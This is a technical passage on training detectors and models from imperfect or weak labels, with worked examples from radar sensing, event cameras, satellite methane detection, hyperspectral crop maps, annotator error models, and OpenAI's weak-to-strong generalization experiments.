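With enough data, the student's score approaches this probability. For example, if the teacher marks 70% of the cases with a certain signal, the average cross-entropy for a student score of S is −[0.7 log S + 0.3 log(1 − S)], which is lowest at S = 0.7.

Suppose two teachers each miss 30% of people, and the radio signal is clear enough to show whether someone is there. One teacher misses people at random. The other misses everyone behind furniture and nobody else, and the furniture leaves a recognizable trace in the signal.

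| Radio signal from | Share of people | Score after random misses | Score after misses behind furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person in the open | 70% | 0.7 | 1 |
| A person behind furniture | 30% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |

If a teacher misses 30% of people at random, all the student's scores fall to 0.7 of what they would be with perfect labels, and lowering the cut-off by the same proportion corrects for this. For example, a faint signal that comes from a person 60% of the time would score 0.6 with perfect labels and pass a cut-off of 0.5, but now it scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and fails. Lowering the cut-off to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 restores every decision that a student with perfect labels would have made. No cut-off can correct for the other teacher's misses, because the student gives a person behind furniture the same score as an empty room.

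A teacher's misses can follow a pattern and still be random with respect to the student's input. A camera misses people in dark rooms, but darkness does not change radio reflections. If dark and bright rooms are otherwise alike, the radio signals from people the camera missed look the same as those from people it detected, so the radio network gives them all the same reduced score.

Real teachers tend to fall between the two extremes. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that the labeled cases are often the more obvious ones. If a teacher marks 10% of the people behind furniture, the student scores them at 0.1. A cut-off of 0.05 would catch them, but in the open it would also raise an alarm at every signal with a 5% chance of being a person. The developer therefore needs a separate cut-off for each situation, and must know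 e(x) to set them. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a way to check whether e(x) is constant. But where e(x) is zero, the labels are the same as if nobody were there, so the labels alone cannot reveal the misses.

Experiments with photographs support the hopeful half of this argument. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) randomly deleted 30% of the labels from a training set, so that training treated those objects as background. The detector's AP, averaged over types of object, fell only from 81.3 to 76.8. It still gave the unlabeled objects fairly high scores, and the researchers advise choosing a new score cut-off for each type of object. When they instead left those objects out of training altogether, the AP was 79.3, so nearly half of the loss came from having fewer examples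 and the rest from the false "background" labels.

Other detectors are less robust. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020) reports that the accuracy of one detector, RetinaNet, dropped significantly as more labels went missing. RetinaNet's training concentrates on examples where the network's prediction differs most from the label, such as a clearly visible object labeled "background".

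Developers can also start with the label and generate the signal, as they did with synthetic tumors. In *MIMORPHEUS*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce the radar echoes that a given human pose would cause. Adding its echoes to the training data reduced the errors of four radar systems by 7–11%. But the generator learned from recordings that a vision model had labeled, so it has no examples of people the camera missed.

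### Radar in sleet and snow

Self-driving cars raise the same problem outdoors. Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of infrared light, outlines a car in fine detail, but ice and snow can block it. Radar passes through snow and rain but gives a blurrier picture that people find hard to label.

*K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) contains 35,000 frames of driving in South Korea, recorded with radar, lidar and cameras in weather from clear to heavy snow. Annotators drew boxes around road users in the lidar data, and software transferred the boxes to the radar data. In sleet, frost formed on the lidar sensor and hid the cars ahead. In heavy snow, five minutes of driving was enough to cover the sensor. Where the lidar did not show a car, the annotators used the radar map and images from a dashboard camera instead.

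A radar network trained on these labels detected cars about as well in bad weather as in good. Its average precision (AP) for cars viewed from above was 58.5 in normal weather, 60.3 in sleet and 56.6 in heavy snow. The AP of a similar lidar network fell from 56.6 in normal weather to 23.1 in sleet and 30.8 in heavy snow.

Sun, Paek and colleagues then replaced the annotators with a lidar network in *Efficient 4D Radar Data Auto-labeling Method using LiDAR-based Object Detection Network* (2024). The network found only 59% of the hand-labeled objects. The table compares radar networks trained on each kind of label and tested against the hand-made labels.

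| Weather | AP with hand-made labels | AP with the lidar network's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| Fog | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| Rain | 49.3 | 48.5 |
| Light snow | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| Heavy snow | 60.3 | 52.0 |
| Sleet | 55.6 | 36.5 |
| All | 56.7 | 54.7 |

Losing 41% of the labels lowered the student's score by only two points overall, so the student must have learned to detect many objects that its teacher missed. In sleet, its score fell by 19 points. Snow and ice barely change the radar data, but the student may have been unable to apply what it had learned in clear weather because about half of the labeled objects in sleet were in parking lots, which appear in no other weather in this collection. If the radar network could recognize a parking lot, it would have learned to repeat its teacher's misses there. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, and the drop of almost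 seven points in normal weather shows that the lidar network also had trouble for other reasons.

When Sun and colleagues left the recordings from sleet and heavy snow out of training, the AP fell further, to 22.4 in sleet and 49.3 in heavy snow. They had expected the poor labels from those recordings to do more harm than good.

### Objects that only one sensor registers

Labels can also mark objects that the student's sensor cannot detect. K-Radar's lidar sits on the roof and its radar at the front bumper, where other cars block more of the view. *RTNH+* (Kong, Paek and Cho, 2023) found that 26% of the labels were for objects invisible to the radar. Such labels train a network to report cars without evidence for them, which leads to false alarms. Identifying and revising these labels raised average precision (AP) by about two points.

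When lidar misses an object, developers have to decide how training should treat the missing label. *RadarOSV* (2026) divides the space around a car into 20-centimeter cubes and uses lidar to label each one as free, ground or object. Training ignores the cubes that lie between the laser beams or outside the lidar's coverage. It penalizes the network for reporting any object in cubes hidden behind another object, because the network would otherwise report many false objects there. This also penalizes correct reports when the radar detects something hidden from the lidar. Since a radar network can often detect that one place lies behind another, it is likely to learn to miss the same hidden objects as the lidar.

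Using two teachers helps if they miss different things. *Automatic Labelling & Semantic Segmentation with 4D Radar Tensors* (Sun, Roldan and Fioranelli, 2025) combines lidar and camera data to label radar recordings. But both sensors depend on light, so thick fog can make them miss the same things. *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (2025) reports that labels made from camera images alone got worse as fog increased, and that combining the images with radar helped, especially in heavy fog. The radar then helps produce its own labels, though, so they are a less independent test of what it can detect.

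### Event cameras labeled from video

Some sensors produce data too fast for people to label. In an event camera, each pixel independently reports changes in brightness within microseconds, so the camera produces a stream of tiny signals instead of pictures. *A Large Scale Event-based Detection Dataset for Automotive* (de Tournemire, Nitti and colleagues, 2020) presents 39 hours of driving data in which people drew boxes for only one to four moments per second, about 255,000 boxes in all.

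For *Learning to Detect Objects with a 1 Megapixel Event Camera*, Perot, de Tournemire and colleagues (2020) mounted an ordinary video camera beside the event camera. Commercial software drew boxes around the cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers in every frame of the 60-frame-per-second video, and a geometric formula transferred the boxes to the event camera's view. This produced 25 million boxes from less than 15 hours of driving.

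The method put some boxes slightly out of place because the cameras did not match perfectly in time or position. The student corrected some of these errors, as long as they fell evenly around the objects. It had more trouble with the labeling software's mistakes, such as confusing one type of object with another.

An object also produces events only if it or the camera moves, so a parked car in front of a stationary vehicle appears on video but not in the event data. The researchers therefore ignored the first half second of each recording, when such a car might not yet have produced any events. They gave the network a memory so it could keep track of cars that stopped later. They also dropped boxes too small for the event camera's lower resolution.

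The event network reached the same AP as a network trained on grayscale video, but the same software had labeled both the training and test data, so this partly measured agreement with the teacher. The event network probably did better than its teacher at night. It had trained only on daylight recordings but still found cars and people in the dark, where the grayscale network did much worse. The labeling software was not accurate enough at night to grade either network, so the researchers could only show examples.

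In an earlier project, Chen (2017) trained an event-camera car detector on labels from a video network (*Pseudo-labels for Supervised Learning on Dynamic Vision Sensor Data*). The detector reached an average precision of 40.3 on test data labeled by people.

### Checking the teacher

A developer has to check a sample by hand and calculate the teacher's miss rate separately for each situation that the student's sensor can distinguish. An average is not enough, because both teachers in the furniture example miss 30% of people, but only one teacher's errors do lasting harm. The people who check the sample also need a better view than the teacher had.

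The eight extra cameras provided that view for RF-Pose. For driving, *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* (2026) uses precise satellite positioning on target vehicles and a scanned 3D model of each one, so researchers can calculate where a vehicle is even when something blocks every sensor's view of it. This works only for vehicles in the experiment. *Fog-FWL* (2026) describes lidar recordings of scenes before and after researchers filled them with fog. The labels for object positions come from about 100 fog-free frames of each scene, so the fog cannot affect them, and experts checked the results. The scene has to stay the same between the two recordings.

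An easier check is to look at the student's false alarms. Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) did this in *DinoRADE* with a system that combines radar and camera data. K-Radar's maintainers had already used lidar and cameras to help add missing labels, but some of the "false" detections were still real vehicles without a label, especially parked cars and oncoming traffic. In one highway scene, the system found three vehicles driving ahead, but only the nearest had a label, so the other two counted as errors. During training, the same kind of gap in the labels penalizes a network for detecting real vehicles.

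In that scene, anyone can confirm the two vehicles in the camera image. This check is not always possible, because Leitgeb and colleagues estimate that weather blocks at least part of the camera's view in about half of K-Radar's frames. Reviewing false alarms also finds only the objects that the student reported despite its labels. If training has taught the student to ignore people behind furniture, it raises no alarm to review.

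## Methane in hyperspectral satellite images

Methane is transparent to visible light, so an ordinary camera can't be used to label it the way one can label radio recordings of people. Satellites detect the gas from infrared light, and the people who label the images work from a map that software computes from the satellite's measurements. If the map is misleading, every labeler can make the same mistake. Researchers have checked labelers directly by releasing a measured amount of gas as a satellite passes over and asking the labelers whether they can find it.

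### A spectrum in every pixel

A color photograph stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A hyperspectral image stores up to several hundred, each giving the brightness in a narrow band of wavelengths. NASA's EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station, records 285 bands between 381 and 2,493 nanometers. Humans can't see wavelengths much longer than 700 nanometers. Each pixel covers a 60-meter square on the ground, and each image covers about 77 by 75 kilometers.

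The numbers for one pixel form a spectrum, which helps identify the material on the ground. Methane in the air absorbs some of the sunlight on its way down and back up, notably at wavelengths around 2,300 nanometers, in the shortwave infrared. People can rarely see a plume when three infrared bands are displayed as red, green and blue, because differences in the ground change the brightness of the image much more than the gas does.

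### How the matched filter makes a map

Software can separate the gas from the ground with a matched filter, which treats a pixel's spectrum **x** as

**x** = **μ** + α**t** + noise.

Here **μ** is the average spectrum of the background, **t** is the change that one unit of methane causes in each band, and α is the amount of methane. The noise is everything else that makes pixels differ, mainly the ground. Its covariance matrix **Σ** records how much each band varies and which bands vary together.

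If the noise were equally strong in every band and unrelated between bands, the best estimate of α would come from projecting the departure from the background, **x** − **μ**, onto **t**. Real bands vary together, since a dark field is dark in most of them. The filter therefore multiplies both **x** − **μ** and **t** by **Σ**^(−1/2), which evens out the noise, and then projects one onto the other. *Multi-Sensor Methane Mapping in a Unified Framework* (2026) describes the same steps for three current satellites. The result is

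α = **t**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**) / (**t**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**t**).

Take an image with two bands, where methane absorbs in band A and not in band B. Both have an average brightness of 100 and a variance of 100, and their covariance is 90. The unit of methane is the ppm·m, a concentration in parts per million multiplied by the depth of the gas in meters. If 1,000 ppm·m darkens band A by 10, then **t** = (−0.01, 0). The inverse **Σ**⁻¹ is 1/1,900 times the matrix with rows (100, −90) and (−90, 100), and the formula becomes

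α = −100(A − 100) + 90(B − 100).

| Pixel | A | B | Methane on the map (ppm·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ground, no methane | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Darker ground, no methane | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Average ground, 1,000 ppm·m of methane | 90 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average ground, 200 ppm·m of methane | 98 | 100 | 200 |
| Roof that absorbs in band A, no methane | 90 | 100 | 1,000 |

The darker ground and the strong plume look the same in band A but differ in band B. The map still varies on ground without methane, with a standard deviation of about 440 ppm·m, so a 200 ppm·m plume is hard to pick out. The roof has the same values as the strong plume in both bands, so no formula that uses only those bands can separate them. Adding more bands helps unless the material resembles methane in those too.

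The software must estimate **μ** and **Σ** from the image itself. If the pixels it uses contain methane, the gas looks like part of the background and becomes harder to detect. *Fast and Accurate Retrieval of Methane Concentration from Imaging Spectrometer Data* (2020) introduced a version called Mag1c that subtracts the methane found so far, estimates the background again and repeats. Mag1c also corrects for brightness, because gas over dark ground removes less light. *MethaneMapper* (2023) argues that a single covariance matrix for all terrain cannot give good estimates, since soil, rock and plants absorb differently.

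### How the map shapes the labels

The United Nations Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) looks for large leaks in satellite data and notifies governments and companies. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García et al., 2025) describes how MARS analysts label methane plumes. The analysts look mainly at a matched-filter map. They can also consult a color image, maps of pipelines and other infrastructure, wind data, and earlier or later images of the same place. At least two analysts verify each plume, and a third must confirm it before anyone sends a notice.

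The extra material matters because roads, solar panels, mountain ridges and dunes can all look like methane on the map. Bue, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation*, also list farm plastics, fertilizer and roofs. They estimate that false readings as strong as a real plume make up 1–5% of the pixels in a typical map, while labeled plumes made up less than 1% of the pixels in their aerial surveys. Even experts struggle to tell some of these false readings from plumes, but an analyst can dismiss one that follows a road or reappears unchanged in every image while the wind shifts.

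The map can also fail to show real gas. A plume that drifts across a dark river may appear cut in two, and a weak plume may not show up at all. Analysts would then label the pixels where the gas doesn't show as free of methane, no matter how many of them checked the map.

Experts who agree that a plume is real may still disagree about where it ends. Bue and colleagues had four experts outline the same plumes, and the outlines differed at the edges. Software can draw the outline at a fixed concentration instead, but someone has to choose that threshold. If four pixels along a plume have readings of 1,200, 800, 400 and 300 ppm·m, a threshold of 250 includes all four, 500 includes two and 1,000 includes one.

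How much of a plume the labels cover affects the scores of any network tested on them. Bue and colleagues trained networks of the same design on aerial and EMIT images. The aerial labels covered only the concentrated part of each plume, above 500 ppm·m, while the EMIT labels included a margin around it. On the aerial images, 35% of the pixels the network marked were inside a label, and it marked 63% of the labeled pixels. On the EMIT images, the figures were 71% and 52%. Bue and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the labeling rules, though EMIT's maps were also cleaner.

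The networks in MARS receive the matched-filter map and a color image, not the full spectrum, so they have less information than the analysts, who can compare images from different dates. A network given all the bands could use information that the map discards, and Růžička and colleagues expect it might reject more false plumes. But if its labels came from people reading the map, it would still learn to ignore plumes too weak to show there, much as a network trained on dentists' labels learns to ignore faint texture.

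### Detectors scored against analysts

STARCOP, a widely used public data set, pairs Mag1c maps with hand-drawn plume outlines. It has 3,425 training tiles and 342 test tiles, cut from aerial images. Bue and colleagues criticize it for using as many tiles with plumes as without, because a small sample of ordinary ground contains few of the surfaces that resemble methane. A network can therefore do well on the test but raise many false alarms in use. *A Fast Methane Detection Pipeline on Board Satellites* (2026) describes a harder test of 52 satellite scenes. Half contain no methane, and half of those show places known to cause false alarms, such as cities and solar farms.

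For MARS, Růžička and colleagues built a larger collection from EMIT, with 3,806 plumes and 5,965 places that analysts had checked and found clear. They tested their networks on images from dates not used for training, and also on 200 complete images, 105 of which contained plumes.

| Method | Plumes found, of 311 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on the map | 225 | 79,273 |
| Earlier network design, using Mag1c maps | 137 | 5,789 |
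| New network, average of five | 213 | 3,565 |
| The five new networks combined | 207 | 1,501 |

The combined system averaged the networks' outputs. Each network had learned slightly different patterns, so their outputs often differed on unfamiliar terrain, and averaging suppressed alarms that only one or two networks produced. The combined system still produced between seven and eight false alarms per image.

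By February 2026, after eleven months in use, the system had processed 25,024 scenes. Analysts had confirmed 2,851 of its detections as leaks and rejected 28,738, so about one in eleven of the detections they reviewed was correct. They had yet to review about 113,000 more. They had also found 1,076 leaks that the system missed, so its sensitivity was 73%. It found 79% of the leaks from oil and gas but only 63% of those from coal mines, which are often in mountains and were rare in the training data.

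That sensitivity is relative to what the analysts found, so leaks that did not show on the map are missing from both counts. Bue and colleagues restricted their test further, to clear images in which experts could identify every plume from the map alone. Their EMIT network found 59% of the labeled plumes, and 82% of its detections were correct. The share of correct detections was much lower in MARS, probably in part because its images were less selectively chosen.

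Companies sometimes supply better evidence. In Libya, MARS detected gas from a flare that the wind had blown out, and the operator relit the flare in June 2025. In Oman, notices led an operator to a faulty valve and a leaking pipe. Such reports confirm only leaks that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how many leaks went undetected.

### Gas released at a hidden rate

In autumn 2022, a Stanford group set up two trailers of compressed natural gas in the Arizona desert and released gas through a stack while satellites passed overhead. A flow meter recorded the rate. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) reports how six teams of analysts interpreted the images. The teams knew the location and the approximate maximum rate, 1.5 metric tons of methane per hour, but not whether any gas was flowing during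 a given pass, or how much.

The paper's 134 estimates include 13 for which the satellite had not been pointed at the site. The results for the other 121 are as follows.

| | Team reported methane | Team reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Gas released | 46 | 41 |
| No gas released | 0 | 34 |

(The bottom row includes a release of 5 kilograms per hour, far too small for the satellite involved.)

The teams detected 53% of the releases and raised no false alarms. Of the 41 misses, 25 involved Sentinel-2 and Landsat, which cover wide areas but record only a few broad bands. The smallest release they detected, 33 kilograms per hour, appeared in an image from WorldView-3, whose pixels are under four meters across.

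The test could grade the labelers because the correct answers came from a meter rather than the map. On the Sentinel-2 images, one team classified every release correctly and another detected none. Without the meter, nobody could have known whether the first team was reporting gas that wasn't there or the second was missing gas that was. A network trained on the second team's labels would have scored perfectly against them by never reporting methane. Developers can run a network on the same images and grade it against the meter readings.

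The teams also estimated the rate of each release. A common method, which MARS uses as well, is

rate = mass of gas in the plume × wind speed / length of the plume.

If a plume one kilometer long contains 93 kilograms of methane and the wind blows at 10.8 kilometers per hour, the source emits about one metric ton per hour. An error in the plume's outline or the wind speed causes an error in the estimated rate. In the Arizona test, 55% of the estimates were within 50% of the true rate, and the estimates ranged from 56% too low to 456% too high. The teams' 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 70% of the time.

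One company, Maxar, discovered after submitting its results that it had misread a library of absorption data, which probably made its estimates 2.3 times too high. Without Maxar, 63% of the estimates were within 50% of the true rate. A matched filter is vulnerable to this kind of mistake because halving every number in **t** doubles every α but leaves the plumes' shapes and positions unchanged. Analysts reviewing the map would have little reason to suspect an error. Comparing the estimates with the meter readings made the error clear because Maxar's best-fit line had a slope of 2.33 instead of the correct 1.

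Developers can plant plumes in software, as they do with synthetic tumors, more cheaply than they can release real gas. Bue and colleagues trained networks on simulated plumes added to real backgrounds. The networks' F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, was nearly 1 on other simulated plumes but no higher than 0.3 on real aerial images. The simulation left out gas that seeps from a wide area and changes in the wind over time, which a physical release includes.

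### What one site in the desert leaves untested

The absence of false alarms is only limited evidence that the teams would rarely raise them. Even 34 independent verdicts without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 10%, and these were not all independent, since several came from different teams looking at the same image. The teams also had only one place to check, while a MARS network searches an image of about 1.6 million pixels. In some of the Arizona maps, a pond and a highway looked as much like methane as the real plume did. The teams chose correctly with the help of the stack's known location and images from days when they could be fairly sure that no gas was flowing, such as a public holiday. Sherwin and colleagues suggest that future tests use several possible sources.

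The desert site was close to ideal in other ways. It had little equipment, whereas a gas plant has roofs, tanks and flares that can interfere with the filter. The skies were usually clear. On one cloudy day, two teams detected a release of 433 kilograms per hour from a WorldView-3 image, a third reported nothing and a fourth discarded the image. The gas came from a single stack, so the results provide little evidence about landfills, where gas rises from a large area.

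The range of release rates also limits the conclusions. Among the hyperspectral satellites with 30-meter pixels, only Italy's PRISMA was tested on a release below 1 metric ton per hour, and its analysts found one of 0.41. In New Mexico's oil fields, a satellite that found every source above 1 metric ton per hour would detect at most 20% of the methane from well sites. If it found every source above 0.2, the figure would be 62%. Performance between 0.2 and 1 metric ton per hour therefore matters a great deal, but the test provided very little evidence about it. EMIT, the source of most MARS detections, was unavailable for the test.

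### A soybean field that was partly bare soil

Maps of crops and other land cover may also need planted truth, because their labels can be wrong even though anyone can walk into a field and see what is growing. The standard hyperspectral example is Indian Pines, an image of Indiana farmland recorded from an aircraft in June 1992, with 220 bands and pixels 20 meters across. Around the same time, observers visited the fields, took photographs and wrote notes by hand. Somebody then reduced those records to a map with 16 classes, which gives large areas a single label such as "soybeans, minimum tillage".

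Chehdi and Cariou (2019), in *Learning or assessment of classification algorithms relying on biased ground truth data*, compared the map with the notes and photographs. In one field that the map labels entirely as soybeans, a photograph shows brown strips that are probably bare soil. The strips match variations in the hyperspectral image and in an aerial photograph taken three months earlier. The observers noted large variations in another field with the same label, but the map omits them.

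A program that correctly finds the bare strips scores lower against this map than one that labels the whole field as soybeans, as happens with any faulty reference. Chehdi and Cariou show that the spectra within a class differ widely, and they split the soybean class into seven groups, but they do not measure how many labels are wrong. Some of the seven groups may just be wetter or drier soil under the same crop, which a farmer would want in one class. The corn and soybeans covered less than 5% of the ground, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Hyperspectral Remote Sensing Scenes*, so the spectra labeled as these crops mostly describe soil.

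The usual way of testing hides the effect of wrong labels. Researchers often pick training pixels at random and test on the rest, which puts neighboring pixels from the same field in both sets. A network can then learn to recognize the field and repeat its label, even for bare strips. Many researchers report accuracies above 95% this way. *Physics-Informed Spectral Modeling for Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) instead took the training pixels from separate patches of land. The best method got 67.1% of the pixels right, according to Wizwand's *Pixel Classification on Indian Pines (IP) Modernized (test)*, a list of published scores. That method used only each pixel's own spectrum, while a network that also used the surrounding pixels reached 48.9%. The drop from 95% has several causes, and these scores don't show how much of it comes from wrong labels and how much from having fewer training pixels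 near the test pixels.

To isolate the effect of labels, researchers need a second, more accurate set of labels for the same pixels. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, used such pairs for other kinds of satellite and aerial images. They trained networks on the worse labels and tested them on the better ones. In one pair, a national land-cover map with 30-meter pixels differed from a one-meter map on 42% of the area. In four of the five pairs, real label errors reduced the networks' accuracy more than simulated errors did. But in four of the five, the real labels were also less accurate than the simulated labels they were matched with, which may explain much of the difference.

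Their comparison among simulated errors is cleaner, because they adjusted each type until the labels were about equally accurate. Shifting the labels by random offsets did the least harm on all nine data sets. Coarse labels, loose outlines and missing objects did more harm, so Saif and colleagues advise agencies to direct their labeling effort to those problems first.

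## Small models labeling for large ones: learning from weak annotators

Saif and colleagues could measure the harm from bad labels because they had better labels for the same pixels. Many developers have only weak annotators, labelers who are less accurate or less informed than the system they help to train. Statisticians have long had methods for getting good answers from such labelers' work. More recently, AI researchers have tested whether a large model can outperform the small model that labels its training data. Both approaches work well when the annotators' mistakes are hard to predict, but badly when the mistakes follow a simple pattern, as they often do when the labeler lacks a sensor.

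### Estimating error rates without the answers

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, even if one is much better than the rest. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was a patient's medical record. Let p(k) be how common answer k is, and let eⱼ(l | k) be the probability that annotator j gives label l when the truth is k. If the annotators' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, then

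P(truth is k | labels) ∝ p(k) × e₁(l₁ | k) × e₂(l₂ | k) × …

The formula requires each annotator's error rate, which can't be counted without knowing the true answers. The method therefore alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the error rates. It can start with the majority's answers, count how often each annotator departs from them, use those rates in the formula to get better answers, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

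With three annotators and a yes/no question, the error rates can be worked out directly. Suppose that each annotator j is right with probability aⱼ, whatever the truth is. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Suppose annotators A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64 for annotator A, so A is right 90% of the time, assuming A does better than chance. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

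These rates change how much each vote counts. If A answers yes while B and C answer no, and both answers are equally common overall, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for yes and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for no, so the majority still wins narrowly.

Suppose all three annotators work from the same video, which suggests the wrong answer in 15% of cases. Each reports what the video suggests, apart from independent slips at the same rates as before. They agree with one another as often as before, so the method gives the same estimates.

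| Annotator | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 71% |
| C | 70% | 64% |

The method measured how reliably each annotator reports what the video suggests. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives similar formulas for three medical tests and concludes that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent.

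A statistician can add shared errors to the model, but then has to guess their form. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that it is nearly impossible to tell from the test results which form is correct. They also found that the estimates hardly depend on the guess if a definitive test is available for even a small percentage of cases.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how large the problem can be with AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors.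 Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps on four data sets, even with access to the right answers. A third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

*JABER* (2026) describes a quality check for cases where AI judges agree. Their agreement could mean that the label is right or that the judges share a bias, and the check updates the probability of each explanation as more judgments come in. This helps only if some of the judges do not share the bias.

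### Correcting the training loss

Developers who know an annotator's error rates can also allow for them during training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how to do this when the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Training normally minimizes a loss, a penalty for each wrong answer. Let ρ₊ be the share of true yes cases that the annotator labels no, and ρ₋ the share of true no cases that the annotator labels yes. Write L₊ for the ordinary loss if the truth is yes, and L₋ for the loss if it is no. The corrected losses are

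label yes: [(1 − ρ₋)L₊ − ρ₊L₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

label no: [(1 − ρ₊)L₋ − ρ₋L₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

The corrected loss, averaged over the annotator's errors, equals the ordinary loss computed against the true labels. For example, an annotator might miss 30% of tumors and mark a tumor on 10% of healthy scans, and the ordinary loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

| System's answer | Corrected loss if the label is "tumor" | Corrected loss if the label is "healthy" |
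|---|---|---|
| Tumor | −0.50 | 1.17 |
| Healthy | 1.50 | −0.17 |

When a system answers "tumor" for a real tumor, its average loss is 0.7 × (−0.50) + 0.3 × 1.17 = 0, the correct loss for a right answer. On artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong.

Suppose instead that the 30% of tumors the annotator misses are all of one faint type. They are all labeled "healthy", so the loss is 1.17 for the right answer ("tumor") and −0.17 for the wrong one ("healthy"). The difference is 1.33, compared with 1 in ordinary training, so the correction pushes the system harder toward the annotator's mistake.

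Giving faint spots their own error rates does not solve this. If the annotator calls every faint spot healthy, the labels contain no information about which ones are tumors. For those spots, ρ₊ = 1 and ρ₋ = 0, so the formula divides by zero.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) covers a version with separate error rates for each case, but developers still have to know the rates. According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), most or all methods at the time required this. Developers either assumed the rates or estimated them from correct labels, several labels per item, or further assumptions. Using several labels per item brings back the problem of shared errors.

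### Training a large model on a small model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems were available to test, so they used small language models in place of the people. They trained a more capable model on the small models' uncorrected labels and tested whether it would be more accurate than the labels.

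They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what the student could achieve. Their measure of success was

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest model's initial training took about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest's.

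| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

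Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less in chess. The weakest result, on predicting people's preferences, is probably the most important for oversight, because reward models in RLHF are trained to predict those preferences.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by letting the student trust itself more. They replaced the teacher's label with the mixture

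(1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer,

where the student's answer is rounded to yes (1) or no (0). They raised α to 0.75 for the largest students, so if the teacher's label is no and the student's answer is yes, training pulls the student toward 0.75. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change sometimes made results worse when the student was only slightly larger than the teacher.

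Training a chain of models, each labeling for a slightly larger one, helped in chess. For predicting preferences, extra training on the text of the chatbot conversations raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. None of these methods worked consistently on all three tasks.

### A weak vision model as teacher

A language model may have read answers to similar questions during its initial training, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues also ran an experiment with images. The teacher, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, labeled 40,000 photographs. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. The researchers trained only a new final layer for each student on AlexNet's labels, then tested the students on 10,000 other photographs.

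| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students outperformed their teacher, AlexNet, at naming objects, although nobody had given them a correct label. The more capable student was more accurate but fell further short of its ceiling. AlexNet received the same photographs as the students, so it had the same information but less ability.

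### Which mistakes the student copies

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. For example, if a teacher is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must be wrong together in at least 10% of all cases.

When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment, which can't be found without correct labels, would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks.

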